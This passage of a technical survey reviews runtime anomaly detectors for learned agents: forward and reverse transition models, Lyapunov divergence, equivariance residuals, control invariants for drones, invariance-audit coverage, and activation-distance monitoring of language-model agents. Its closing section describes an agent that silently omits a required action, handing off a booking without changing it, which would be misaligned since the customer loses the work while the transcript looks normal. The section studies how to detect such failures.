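Among Haider and colleagues' mechanical faults, PEDM was usually better at detecting severe ones, often by a wide margin (1.00 to 0.56 for a strong push on the balanced pole), and DEXTER was usually better at detecting minor ones. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two detectors. However, in nine of the ten pairs, DEXTER scored lower on the severe version of a fault than on the minor one, which is odd because a detector that responds to a fault should find a bigger one easier to detect. The faulty steps always came later in the episode than the normal ones, so part of DEXTER's score on minor faults may reflect the passage of time.

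Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, asked how many of the 794 statistics are necessary, and kept two. One is the mean. Their summary calls it an episode mean, but the algorithm averages over the same ten-step window as DEXTER. The other is a kernel similarity between the latest reading $x_{10}$ and the nine before it,

$$k = s\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{D}{\sigma^2}\right), \qquad D = \sum_{i=1}^{9} (x_{10} - x_i)^2,$$

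which is high when the signal has barely moved. The constant $s$ is 1.5, and the designer has to tune $\sigma$. Isolation forests score the two numbers as before.

DEEDEE did surprisingly well. Its average AUROC was about 0.05 higher than DEXTER's with correlated noise in the observations and about 0.09 higher with correlated noise in the physics. Training took about 2 seconds, compared with 20 minutes for DEXTER and 4 minutes for PEDM. Aljaafari and colleagues report a reduction in computation of about 600-fold, which roughly matches the comparison with DEXTER, but the training times imply a factor of about 110 against PEDM. DEEDEE still doesn't replace a forward model. On severe faults in a simulated reaching arm, it scored between 0.65 and 0.72, while PEDM scored at least 0.95 on four of the five.

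Aljaafari and colleagues do not explain why two features that don't measure correlation should detect correlated noise. A calculation on pure noise with a variance of 1 suggests a reason. When successive values change from independent to correlated at 0.95, the variance of the mean of ten values rises from 0.1 to 0.85, and the expected value of $D$ falls from 18 to about 4. Both features therefore change a great deal even when the noise is no larger.

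DEXTER and DEEDEE don't use the agent's actions, so they have trouble detecting a delayed sensor. Ten delayed readings in a row have the same values as ten genuine readings from earlier. When Mittag and colleagues tested DEXTER on delayed lander readings, its AUROC was 0.51, about chance. PEDM, which compares each change of state with the agent's action, reached 0.73.

### How fast neighbouring trajectories separate

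Another way to describe the shape of a trajectory is to ask whether nearby trajectories stay close. The maximal Lyapunov exponent measures this. If two copies of a system start a distance $\delta_0$ apart and are $\delta_t$ apart after $t$ steps, the exponent $\lambda$ is the rate that fits

$$\delta_t \approx \delta_0\, e^{\lambda t}$$

when the starting gap is tiny and the run is long.

The gap shrinks exponentially when $\lambda$ is negative and grows when it is positive. If the gap grows a hundredfold in 50 steps, for example, $\lambda$ is about 0.09 per step.

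A detector can't rerun the flight from a slightly different start, so it borrows a neighbour from the records. It takes a short window of recent readings $y_t$, finds the most similar window $y_j$ in normal flights, and follows both for $H$ steps:

$$z_t = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \log \frac{\lVert y_{t+h} - y_{j+h} \rVert + \epsilon}{\lVert y_t - y_j \rVert + \epsilon}.$$

Checking whether a flight diverges from its normal neighbour faster than usual has worked badly as a way to detect faults. Across nine lander faults, the average AUROC was 0.54 once Mittag and colleagues compared faulty and clean flights at the same time step.

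Healthy agents' trajectories also separate, which may be part of the trouble. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured Lyapunov exponents for trained policies on seven simulated tasks. On the four harder tasks, which involved a walking or running robot, every learning method produced chaotic motion, in which small differences grow exponentially but stay within bounds. Tilting the walker's torso by 0.0005 degrees at the start led to a visibly different walk after about 50 steps. A detector that treats separation as a warning would have to distinguish separation caused by a fault from this normal separation.

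However, chaos can't be the whole explanation. In Mittag and colleagues' later tests on six tasks, the Lyapunov detector did best on a running robot much like Young and Pugeault's (0.76), and worse on the lander (0.66) and a two-link arm (0.59). The formula itself is fragile because a little sensor noise changes the denominator a lot when the nearest neighbour is very close.

### ACTI and the time-reversal idea

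Those later tests belong to the study in which Mittag and colleagues introduced Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility, or ACTI. It tackles the problem that a large prediction error may only mean that the step was hard to predict. ACTI trains a reverse model alongside the forward one. The forward model predicts the change from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ given the action, and the reverse model predicts the step back from $s_{t+1}$ to $s_t$ given the same action. Assuming bell-shaped errors, each model yields a likelihood for the transition, $q_f$ or $q_r$, and ACTI takes the difference of their logarithms:

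$$i_t = \log q_f(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) - \log q_r(s_t \mid s_{t+1}, a_t).$$

If a touchdown is hard to predict in both directions, both likelihoods fall and the difference between them should hardly change. The idea came from physics, where comparing a process with its time-reversed version shows how irreversible it is. Mittag and colleagues do not claim that $i_t$ measures a physical quantity.

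The next stage is calibration by timestep. Errors tend to change over the course of an episode, so ACTI uses a separate set of clean runs to find the usual mean $\mu(t)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(t)$ of the difference at each step, and computes

$$z_t = \frac{\lvert i_t - \mu(t) \rvert}{\sigma(t)}.$$

The absolute value matters because a fault can raise or lower $i_t$. On a simplified version of the video game Breakout, the absolute deviation had an AUROC of 0.92, while $i_t$ itself was no better than chance. The final score is the average of $z_t$ over the latest 20 steps. This kind of calibration suits a lander, whose flights all begin in the same way, but a warehouse robot that runs all day has no equivalent of step 100.

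Mittag and colleagues compared fifteen detectors on six tasks: the lander, the two-link arm, Breakout, and three simulated robots (a runner, a four-legged robot and a humanoid). They trained ten policies for each task and refitted every detector for each policy, so the results don't depend on a single training run. The main scores average over five strengths of each of four faults: sensor noise, readings that drop to zero, a sudden shift in all readings, and a stuck actuator.

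| Detector | AUROC | False-alarm rate at 95% detection | Average delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.958 | 0.128 | 11.1 |
| PEDM | 0.917 | 0.220 | 12.5 |
| Single forward model | 0.911 | 0.240 | 11.8 |
| DEXTER | 0.905 | 0.206 | 46.4 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.385 | 53.1 |
| Kernel density | 0.715 | 0.608 | 47.2 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.630 | 0.829 | 225.3 |

ACTI's lead was largest on the weakest faults, where it scored 0.923 to PEDM's 0.827. It was also about 127 times faster than PEDM, at 1.7 microseconds per step. DEXTER took a median of 18 milliseconds, nearly all of the lander's 20-millisecond step. DEEDEE was not among the fifteen.

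In their ablations, Mittag and colleagues removed or changed one component at a time and found no measurable benefit from the time-reversal contrast that gives ACTI its name. ACTI-Forward, which keeps the calibration and smoothing but drops the reverse model, had an AUROC 0.002 higher than ACTI's, a difference well within the statistical uncertainty, and raised the alarm about two steps sooner. A version with only the reverse model also did about as well. Mittag and colleagues therefore recommend ACTI-Forward. They suggest that calibration by timestep may already have removed part of the shared difficulty that the contrast was supposed to cancel. The forward and reverse models also learn from the same transitions and may make similar mistakes.

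Smoothing raised the AUROC the most. At the middle fault strength, averaging over 20 steps instead of using one raised it from 0.929 to 0.969, but added four steps of delay. Calibrating each timestep separately, instead of using one mean and spread for the whole episode, added 0.009 to the AUROC and cut the delay by 16 steps. Including the action added 0.010 and cut the delay by six steps.

The gain from smoothing, 0.040, is almost the same as ACTI's overall lead over PEDM, 0.041, though the two figures cover different ranges of fault strength and aren't strictly comparable. PEDM's score had neither the smoothing nor the calibration, and adding them might close much of the gap. In practice, an ordinary forward model seems hard to beat when it is properly calibrated and averaged over a few steps.

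Actions may have added little because the policies were nearly deterministic, so the state usually revealed which action the agent would take. Delayed readings break that link. On the lander with delayed readings, ACTI scored about 0.68 with actions and 0.52 without them.

The 0.958 average covers faults that suit the method fairly well, three of which are edits to recorded readings. When the lander's physics changed so that every movement was larger than it should have been, ACTI scored 0.81 and PEDM 0.79, both well below their headline results. Mahalanobis distance scored 0.55, so the two transition models still clearly outperformed state distance.

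### Predictable steps in unfamiliar territory

A forward model's prediction error measures whether the world responds as it did in training, not whether the agent has been in a similar state before. For example, if a gust carries the lander far to the right of anything in its training flights and then passes, gravity is the same and the engines still work. A forward model that has learned the physics will predict each step almost perfectly. The policy has never practised returning from there and may give senseless commands, but the error will stay low because the craft will still respond to them as predicted.

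Some sensor faults go undetected for a related reason. If the height reading becomes 0.1 too high and stays that way, the first faulty transition contains a jump. After that, every change in height is correct, and the model can detect the offset only where the physics depends on height, as it does near the ground. Slow drift doesn't produce a jump at all. On the lander, Haider and colleagues' PEDM had an AUROC of 1.00 for random sensor noise and 0.74 for gradual sensor drift.

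The obvious remedy is to run a distance detector alongside the forward model. Mittag and colleagues tried this, giving equal weight to ACTI and a Mahalanobis distance computed on the state and action together. The combination had an AUROC of 0.957, no better than ACTI alone, and took almost five steps longer to detect faults. But none of the four faults in that average isolates the case the distance is meant to detect, in which a machine works normally in an unfamiliar situation. The result shows that adding the distance does little harm when transitions are abnormal. How much it helps when they are normal remains untested, and averaging may be the wrong way to combine the two scores, since a low prediction error would lower the combined score even when the distance is high. Separate thresholds, like those Beddow and colleagues use for AWARE's two scores, would avoid that.

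## Broken symmetries as a warning sign

In unfamiliar situations, a policy can output senseless commands while a forward model predicts every step correctly. An invariance signal could detect this because it depends on the policy's own outputs.

### The equivariance residual

Let $f$ be a network, $g$ a transformation of its input and $g'$ the matching transformation of its output. If the network is equivariant, $f(gx) = g'f(x)$ for every input $x$. The equivariance residual measures how badly this fails:

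$$r_g(x) = \lVert f(gx) - g'f(x) \rVert.$$

For a classifier that should recognise a cat whether or not the picture is flipped, $g$ flips the picture and $g'$ is the identity, so the residual is how much the flip changes the prediction. Each transformation requires one extra run of the network.

The residual can indicate unfamiliarity because of how networks usually acquire their symmetries. *iDECODe* (Kaur, Jha and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes symmetries built into a network's structure, which are guaranteed for every possible input, from those learned from examples, such as flipped copies of the training images. When a symmetry is learned, training rewards agreement between $f(gx)$ and $g'f(x)$ only on inputs like the training data, and nothing forces the two to agree on other inputs.

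A network can also preserve a symmetry far outside its training data. Suppose it learns $f(x) = -x$ from numbers between −1 and 1, so that changing the sign of the input should change the sign of the output. If the network has found the exact formula, the residual $f(x) + f(-x)$ is zero even at $x = 1{,}000$. The residual therefore reveals unfamiliar inputs only when the network extrapolates badly, which is common but not certain.

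### The lander's mirror test

For the lander, $g$ is a left–right reflection,

$$g(x, y, v_x, v_y, \theta, \omega, c_1, c_2) = (-x, y, -v_x, v_y, -\theta, -\omega, c_2, c_1),$$

and $g'$ swaps the left and right engine commands and leaves the other two alone. The craft never has to fly the mirrored state. The detector only asks the policy what it would do there.

Suppose the policy gives each command a probability. It gives the right engine 0.70 in a normal state, with the craft slightly to the right of the pad and nearly upright, and 0.80 in an abnormal state, with the craft far to the right, low and almost on its side. The table compares invented probabilities for the mirror image of each state with those the symmetry predicts.

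| Mirrored state | Nothing | Left engine | Main engine | Right engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, expected | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Normal, actual | 0.12 | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Abnormal, expected | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Abnormal, actual | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.15 |

The residual is the straight-line distance between the expected and actual rows. For the normal state it is $\sqrt{0.02^2 + 0.02^2 + 0.01^2 + 0.01^2}$, or about 0.03. For the abnormal state it is $\sqrt{0.05^2 + 0.65^2 + 0.50^2 + 0.10^2}$, or about 0.83, out of a maximum of about 1.41. The policy was more confident in the abnormal state than in the normal one, so its confidence would have given no warning. The residual doesn't show which of the two answers is wrong, and both may be.

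Some policies, including those that Mittag and colleagues trained for the lander, estimate the value of each command and pick the one with the highest value. Comparing only the chosen commands is a crude way to detect broken symmetry. A craft exactly upright above the pad is its own mirror image, so a policy that fires the left engine there breaks the symmetry, probably without doing any harm. *TriScore* (2026), a method for image classifiers, compares all the output probabilities before and after a flip or crop, because checking only the top answer can miss instability in the rest.

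The measure of distance matters too. Kaur and colleagues got relatively poor results from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two sets of probabilities. They point out that a network may give nearly equal probabilities to every answer for both an unfamiliar input and its transformed version, which makes the divergence low. A straight-line distance has the same weakness, so a lander policy that gave every command a probability of 0.25 would pass the mirror test.

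### Guessing the transformation

Kaur and colleagues mostly used a less obvious form of the residual: the prediction error of a network trained to identify which transformation had been applied to an image. The expected output is then $g$ itself, whatever the image shows. A network trained on upright photographs of animals can detect when one has been turned on its side, but it may be unable to identify which way up an unfamiliar object goes.

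The iDECODe detector applies several random transformations to each new image, adds up the errors, and uses a calibration set to convert the total into a conformal p-value. An unfamiliar image may behave like a familiar one under one transformation, but it is less likely to do so under many. In the main experiment, the familiar images came from CIFAR-10 and the unfamiliar ones from five other datasets. The transformations combined scaling, quarter turns and shifts of the corners. The last column gives the AUROC of a simple baseline that treats an image as unfamiliar when an ordinary classifier's highest class probability is low.

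| Unfamiliar images | iDECODe, 1 transformation | iDECODe, 20 transformations | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.929 | 0.965 | 0.879 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 0.795 | 0.879 | 0.899 |
| ImageNet (objects) | 0.822 | 0.896 | 0.873 |
| CIFAR-100 (objects) | 0.726 | 0.799 | 0.831 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.969 | 1.000 | 0.835 |

Using more transformations helped on every collection. Most of iDECODe's lead over the baseline comes from Places365. On the other four collections, iDECODe averages 0.885 and the baseline averages 0.871. iDECODe did worse on CIFAR-100, whose images are the most like those of CIFAR-10.

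Out-of-distribution sound recordings were harder to detect. Kaur and colleagues trained classifiers on groups of sounds with short stretches of time or bands of frequency blanked out, then measured how much the prediction changed when new stretches or bands were blanked out. With 20 transformations, the average AUROC was 0.60, compared with 0.55 for the baseline. iDECODe did much better on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a classifier. With five transformations, its AUROC was between 0.95 and 0.97 for four kinds of attack on two classifiers, although it had not trained on any of the attacks.

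### Time windows

A test on single states can't detect late sensor readings, for the same reason that distance can't. *CODiT* (Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea from single images to windows of consecutive readings, usually 16 video frames. It doubles the window's speed, shuffles the frames, reverses them, reverses only the second half, or leaves the window unchanged, and the network again has to guess which. ACTI used time reversal differently, to compare forward and reverse predictions, and this brought no measurable benefit.

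A camera frozen on one frame shows why this works. Each frame looks normal, so a detector that scores frames separately has little evidence of a fault. But a window of identical frames stays the same when shuffled, reversed or sped up, so no network can identify which transformation was applied. If all five transformations are equally likely, any network's predictions will be right only a fifth of the time on average.

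CODiT's weather tests used simulated driving footage. The normal footage showed clear days, and image-editing software gradually added bad weather or darkness to the test footage. CODiT's AUROC was 0.997 for fog, 0.967 for snow and 0.989 for night, compared with 0.861, 0.975 and 0.956 for the best of three earlier detectors. In real footage of cars skidding, where the order of the frames matters more, performance rose from between 0.85 and 0.88 with three transformations to 0.91 with five. CODiT also outperformed the only earlier detector that used frame order, on the skidding cars and on simulated frozen cameras.

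Kaur and colleagues also tested CODiT beyond video, on walking records from 16 healthy people and 27 patients with neurological diseases, using frequency filters as the transformations. On windows of 16 readings, CODiT scored 0.94 for Huntington's disease but only 0.69 for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, where a simpler detector scored 0.78. The test set included only five healthy people, so these figures are rough.

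CODiT draws several random transformations for each window, computes a p-value for each, and combines them by Fisher's method, which assumes that the p-values are independent. Kaur and colleagues use that assumption to prove a limit on the false-alarm rate. But every p-value describes the same window, so a harmless oddity in the window can lower all of them at once, and the proven limit seems too low, though the false-alarm rate matched the target on average in an experiment on the skidding data. The proof also covers only one window at a time. Kaur and colleagues note that in a long sequence, the false-alarm rate may exceed the target unless every window has a fresh calibration set.

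Like DEXTER, CODiT would probably miss the lander's late readings unless its windows included the engine commands.

### Diffusion models

Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. At each step, a network estimates the score, the direction in which to change a noisy image to make it more like the training images. If images appear in the training data about as often flipped as unflipped, the score should be equivariant, meaning that flipping the noisy image should flip the direction. *GEPC* (Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues, 2026) uses failures of this relation to detect unfamiliar images.

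GEPC adds noise to the new image, transforms the result, asks the network for a direction, and undoes the transformation. It then compares this with the direction for the untransformed image:

$$R_t(x_t, g) = \lVert g^{-1} f(g x_t, t) - f(x_t, t) \rVert^2,$$

where $x_t$ is the image at noise level $t$. The final score averages this over several noise levels and seven transformations (flips, quarter and half turns, one-pixel shifts, and no change), after dividing by the size of the direction itself. It requires no further training of the diffusion model. Rouzoumka and colleagues expect equivariance to hold where training images are common, because that is where training corrects the network. In other places, training hardly constrains it.

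In the main test, GEPC used one diffusion model trained on photographs of faces and tried to separate nine pairs of image collections. Its average AUROC was 0.908. Two other methods that used the same model scored slightly higher, at 0.928 and 0.918, and needed only 10 runs of the network per image, compared with GEPC's 16. GEPC scored at least 0.999 on the five pairs that included faces, but it averaged 0.79 on the other four and could barely separate CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 (0.554). The method seems to be very good at recognising whether an image resembles the model's training data and much weaker at telling apart two kinds of image that don't.

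A second test applied a diffusion model trained without radar data to radar images of the sea. The residual was low over open water and higher at ships and their wakes, which gave a rough map of the unusual objects.

Rouzoumka and colleagues also try to prove that the residual must grow as an image moves away from the training data. Their lower bound is meaningful only if the constant describing how strongly the network pulls distant images back exceeds the constant limiting how fast its output can change. Their own assumptions imply that it can't. The function $f(x) = -x$ shows why no such guarantee is possible without further assumptions, since it pulls harder the further away $x$ is but its residual is zero everywhere.

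The experiments with iDECODe, CODiT and GEPC all used recorded or simulated data. None tested a detector on a learned agent that was controlling anything, so it is unknown how well these methods would work on a lander's policy.

### Physical relations in robotic vehicles

Some expected relations come from physics and engineering, and a designer can check them without transforming anything. For example, when the lander is off the ground in still air with its engines off, its sideways velocity and spin should stay constant. If they change, something is wrong with the craft, its sensors or its surroundings.

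Choi, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles*, built a monitor for drones and ground rovers around what they call control invariants. These are equations for how a particular vehicle, under its own control program, responds to a target such as "roll to 10 degrees". (A forward-invariant set, which a system never leaves once inside, is a different idea.) For each vehicle they fitted

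$$h_{t+1} = A h_t + B u_t, \qquad \hat y_t = C h_t + D u_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the target, $h_t$ is the model's internal state and $\hat y_t$ is the predicted response. The form of the equations comes from textbook physics and a standard control method, which leaves only the numbers in the four matrices to estimate. For one drone, about five flights were enough.

The monitor runs these equations alongside the vehicle. It averages the squared gap between predicted and measured response over a window, and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold set by the largest error in normal flights. For the same drone, the window was 2.6 seconds. Within a window the model runs on its own predictions instead of restarting from each sensor reading, so false readings can't pull it off course. When the window ends without an alarm, the model resets to the vehicle's measured state, which stops small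 errors from building up.

Choi and colleagues tested the monitor on ten vehicles, four real and six simulated. They tested one vehicle with two different control programs, which made eleven set-ups. Each set-up completed 20 new missions without a false alarm. In 20 more missions per set-up, they falsified sensor readings, replaced motor signals or corrupted control settings, and the monitor detected every attack, after an average of 0.2 seconds. Checking the equations slowed the control programs by less than 2.3%.

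Twenty missions are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate for any one vehicle. Even if 14% of missions triggered a false alarm, the chance of seeing none in 20 would be about 5%. The attacks were also mostly violent. In a test of weaker attacks on one drone, even the 10% setting replaced the roll reading with a random value of up to 36 degrees in either direction. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who closely imitated the vehicle's normal motion might escape detection, though they think this would be hard to do from outside.

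Their wind test is more relevant to ordinary out-of-range cases. The error stayed small at wind speeds up to 25 metres per second, which is storm force, and jumped at 30. They consider an alarm reasonable in such conditions, and it would be correct if the specified range stopped at 25.

This is the only method so far in this section that has been tested on working machines, but none of them had a learned policy. They ran conventional autopilots, which simple linear equations can approximate well. A neural network's policy may not behave like any such equation. For a learned agent, modelling only the machine, with the agent's commands as input, would probably be safer, and would make the method similar to the forward models of the previous section. VORTEX's *Runtime Invariant Checking in Robotic Systems and Deep Learning Models*, the abstract of a 2024 keynote, describes a further extension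 that checks whether activity inside a neural network keeps its usual statistical distribution.

### When the signal fails

A symmetry built into a network can't serve as a warning sign, because the residual is zero for every input. But building in symmetries often makes agents better. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) compares two networks that had to turn a block to a given angle after training on only a quarter of the possible orientations. For the network with built-in rotational symmetry, the average error in the other orientations was 1.09 times the error in the familiar ones. For an ordinary network, it was 1.85 times. The test was small, with 30 tasks for each quarter of the circle.

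The version with built-in symmetry raises no alarm in the new orientations, which is fine because it works in them, but it would also raise no alarm for a much heavier block. A lander's designers could keep some of the signal by symmetrising an ordinary policy after training. They would average its output for the real state with its mirrored-back output for the mirrored state, which makes the combined policy symmetric. They could still measure how much the two outputs disagree before averaging.

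A steady wind breaks the mirror symmetry. If it blows from the left, a good policy should lean the craft to the left, and the mirror image of that behaviour would be wrong in the same wind. A policy that had learned to land in this wind would therefore have high residuals on normal flights. The symmetry returns if the agent also observes the wind and the mirror test reverses it. If the policy trained without wind and then encounters it, the mirror test does not detect the wind directly. The policy is the same function as before, so its residual changes only if the wind carries the craft into states where its actions are inconsistent under mirroring.

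The same is true of engine faults, because the mirror test checks the policy and not the craft. To find a faulty engine, the detector has to apply the symmetry to the physics. Suppose burning the left engine normally changes the spin by 0.04 and burning the right engine changes it by −0.04. If the left engine weakens and changes the spin by only 0.02, the two no longer mirror each other. But if both engines weaken equally, to 0.02 and −0.02, the symmetry still holds and the residual is zero. A forward model would catch this fault easily, because it predicts how large the change should be.

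Sensor faults can also preserve the symmetry. If the sideways position, sideways velocity, tilt and spin all read zero in mid-air, the craft appears to be upright above the pad, and the mirrored state is identical to the original. The mirror test looks more promising for a fault in the lander benchmark where Mittag and colleagues shuffle the values of some variables across time. Each variable keeps its usual range, but the combinations no longer make sense. A policy might well treat such a combination and its mirror image inconsistently, but their benchmark doesn't test for it.

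Finally, the policy may never have been equivariant, because reward doesn't require symmetry. A policy that always approaches the pad from the left can score as well as a balanced one, but its residual will be high on many normal flights. The lander policy that Gross and colleagues tested was especially unsafe after a push down and to the right, which suggests it was lopsided, although the test's fixed terrain may have been lopsided too. Developers can train on mirrored copies of each flight to encourage symmetry, but they should still check the residuals on normal flights before relying on the symmetry test, since a threshold set above high normal residuals will miss many anomalies.

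### Testing whether a symmetry holds

Designers who aren't sure that a system is symmetric can test the assumption on recorded data. *Testing for geometric invariance and equivariance* (Christie and Aston, 2022) explains that averaging a model over a real symmetry can only reduce its expected error. A model that imposes a symmetry the system doesn't have converges to the wrong answer, and more data won't fix the error.

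Their first test suits the lander's physics. Let $X$ be a state and command, and $Y$ the change in state that follows. The test picks a recorded transition $(X_i, Y_i)$ at random, mirrors it, and finds the real transition $(X_j, Y_j)$ whose starting point is closest to the mirrored one. If the physics is symmetric, the two outcomes should be similar. The test computes

$$D_{ij} = \lVert g'Y_i - Y_j \rVert - V(gX_i, X_j),$$

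where $V$ is the largest difference that the gap between the two starting points could explain. What remains should be noise. Suppose noise alone pushes $D$ above some limit at most 5% of the time. In 100 such comparisons, one would expect no more than about five above the limit. If there are twelve, the p-value is about 0.004 and the symmetry is doubtful.

In simulations, the test rejected false symmetries almost every time once it had enough data, and it correctly rejected left–right reflection as a symmetry of handwritten digits such as 3. But the user has to know $V$ and the size of the noise. Christie and Aston offer a second version that needs only the general form of $V$. It takes more computation, has less power to detect false symmetries, and rejects true ones slightly too often in samples of 50 or fewer.

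*Non-Parametric Hypothesis Tests for Distributional Group Symmetry* (Chiu and Bloem-Reddy, 2023) presents tests that avoid these assumptions. One checks whether the data as a whole look the same after random transformations. This test would not suit a lander that usually starts to the left of the pad, because its flights would be lopsided even if the physics were symmetric. Another checks whether outcomes are symmetric given the starting point. For the lander, one would mirror every transition that starts on the left, so that all of them start on the right, and record which ones were mirrored. If the physics is symmetric, that record should not help predict the outcome once the starting state and command are known.

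Both papers assume independent observations, but consecutive steps of a flight are not independent, so drawing one transition from each flight would be safer. Passing such a test doesn't prove that the symmetry holds, because the test can easily miss a real asymmetry when there is little data or a lot of noise.

### How much a set of tests covers

The mirror test has only one transformation, so each state needs one comparison. Other agents need to be tested under many more. A language model that uses tools should choose the same tool whether or not someone translates the request, rewords it, changes its layout or adds a polite greeting. These four yes-or-no changes give 16 versions of one request, and 120 pairs to compare. An auditor who has compared all 120 may seem very thorough.

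*Interpolation Is Not Invariance* (Ahnouch and Elaachak, 2026) shows that the number of pairs is a poor measure of coverage. If version 1 gets the same answer as version 2, and version 2 the same as version 3, then versions 1 and 3 must also agree, so comparing them adds nothing. There are $q(q-1)/2$ pairs among $q$ versions but only $q-1$ independent contrasts. For 16 versions, that is 120 pairs and 15 contrasts. When agreement must be exact, any 15 comparisons that link all 16 versions impose the same constraints as the full 120.

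The same redundancy can invalidate a common check. Suppose an auditor adjusts a model until every pair but one agrees exactly, then uses the last pair to test whether the adjustment generalises. If the last pair closes a loop with the others, it must agree, so the auditor learns nothing from the test. Ahnouch and Elaachak therefore recommend holding out whole requests, including all their versions.

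In practice, answers rarely agree exactly, and small differences can add up. Let $F(v)$ be the model's numerical output for version $v$. Edge drift is the average squared difference between a version and a randomly chosen version that the audit compares it with. Orbit drift is the average squared difference between any two versions drawn at random. ("Orbit" is the mathematical term for the full set of versions.) The main theorem is

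$$\text{orbit drift} \le \frac{\text{edge drift}}{\eta},$$

where $\eta$ is the spectral gap of the network of comparisons. The gap measures how quickly a random walk along the comparisons would mix up all the versions. It is small when some versions are many steps apart, and zero when the comparisons leave any version unconnected to the rest.

The table applies the theorem to four ways of auditing 16 versions, with an edge drift of 0.01. The last column shows how many separate requests an auditor could cover with 480 comparisons.

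| Design | Comparisons per request | Spectral gap | Bound on orbit drift | Requests covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each change alone, from the original | 4 | 0 | none | 120 |
| One loop through all versions | 16 | 0.076 | 0.13 | 30 |
| Four-dimensional cube | 32 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 15 |
| Every pair | 120 | 1.07 | 0.009 | 4 |

In the cube, the auditor compares each version with the four others that differ from it by a single change. The loop goes through all 16 versions, one change at a time, and returns to the start. The loop's bound is much weaker because versions on opposite sides are eight steps apart. If the output rises by 0.1 at each of the first eight steps and falls by 0.1 at each of the next eight, every squared difference along the loop is only 0.01, but the two extremes differ by 0.8. The orbit drift is 0.11, not far below the bound of 0.13.

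The first design is probably the most natural, but it has no bound. It never tests combinations of changes, so a model could handle a translated request and a reworded request but fail on one that is both translated and reworded.

These bounds apply to the true edge drift, and an auditor has only an estimate from a limited number of requests. Ahnouch and Elaachak add an allowance for this before dividing by the gap:

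$$\text{orbit drift} \le \frac{1}{\eta}\left(\text{measured edge drift} + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of requests, $B$ is the largest possible squared difference, and the bound holds with probability $1 - \delta$. With $B = 1$, 95% confidence and the cube's 15 requests, the allowance is 0.32 and the bound rises from 0.02 to 0.65, which is practically useless. Getting it down to 0.04 would take about 15,000 requests. A small audit can still find failures, but it can't certify that there are few of them.

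Ahnouch and Elaachak compared the four designs on a network that judges whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, using changes to the images' brightness, contrast, position and sharpness. They used each audit's results to adjust the network's final layer so that its answers would depend less on these changes. With a moderate adjustment, the cube led to lower drift on new digits than checks from the original image alone. But none of the adjusted networks passed a final check that required a proven reduction in drift and almost no loss of accuracy.

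The most extreme adjustment removed every difference that the audit had measured. When the audit had used only checks from the original image, this reduced drift on new digits to 0.00005, but accuracy fell from 96% to 50%, no better than guessing. A model can easily achieve low drift without being able to do its task. For example, a lander policy that never fires an engine would pass the mirror test in every state but still crash.

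## Internal activations of language-model agents

A language-model agent can fail by omitting a necessary action, as a lander does when it never fires an engine. For example, an agent asked to change a flight booking may look up the customer, write a courteous message and pass the case to a human without changing the booking. No tool returns an error, and the transcript reads like ordinary customer service. A developer with access to the model can also check its internal activations for signs of the failure.

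### What an activation is

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and process them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token, based on that token and the ones before it. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) notes that activations carry rich information about a model's computations but are opaque to human readers. A distance detector can still use them without interpreting them.

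A run can contain thousands of tokens, so the designer has to choose which activations to use. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, use one activation per step, taken from the final layer at the last token of the prompt, when the model has processed the whole conversation so far but has not begun to write its next message or tool call. Every step has such a point, so different kinds of steps can be compared. The model already computes this activation as it runs, and scoring a whole run takes about a third of a millisecond on one processor core.

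### Distance from successful runs

Their dataset, SILENT-Bench, uses tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer of an airline or a shop. A run succeeds if the company's database ends up in the right state. In the main test, only 64 of Llama-3.1-8B's 660 runs succeeded.

From the steps of successful runs, the detector computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each of the $d$ numbers in an activation. The score of a new activation $h_t$ at step $t$ is

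$$z_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \left\lVert \frac{h_t - \mu}{\sigma} \right\rVert,$$

which is a kind of average distance from the mean, in standard deviations. A typical normal step scores about 1. The score of the run is its largest step score, $\max_t z_t$, on the view that one abnormal step is enough to make a run abnormal.

The formula resembles the Mahalanobis distance but ignores correlations. It would give a score of 2 to both (2, 2) and (2, −2), the two lander states that were easy to distinguish by Mahalanobis distance. The simplification is understandable because a full covariance matrix for 4,096 numbers has about 8.4 million distinct entries, which would have to be estimated from only 64 successful runs.

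Naagarajan and Streif call the detector label-free. It needs no labelled failures, but someone still has to identify successful runs, for example from their outcomes. This identification can be imperfect. In a smaller set of 165 runs, the AUROC hardly changed when they mixed failures into the reference, up to 30% of it. Most steps of a failed run look normal, so adding failed runs barely moves the mean.

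The table gives the AUROC of the activation distance and of several alternatives on the 660 runs. Text similarity compares the wording of a run with the average wording of successful runs. The judge is another language model, which read each transcript and estimated the probability of failure.

| Signal | All runs | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation distance | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |
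| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Transcript length | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Text similarity | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 |
| Language-model judge | 0.433 | 0.417 | 0.521 |

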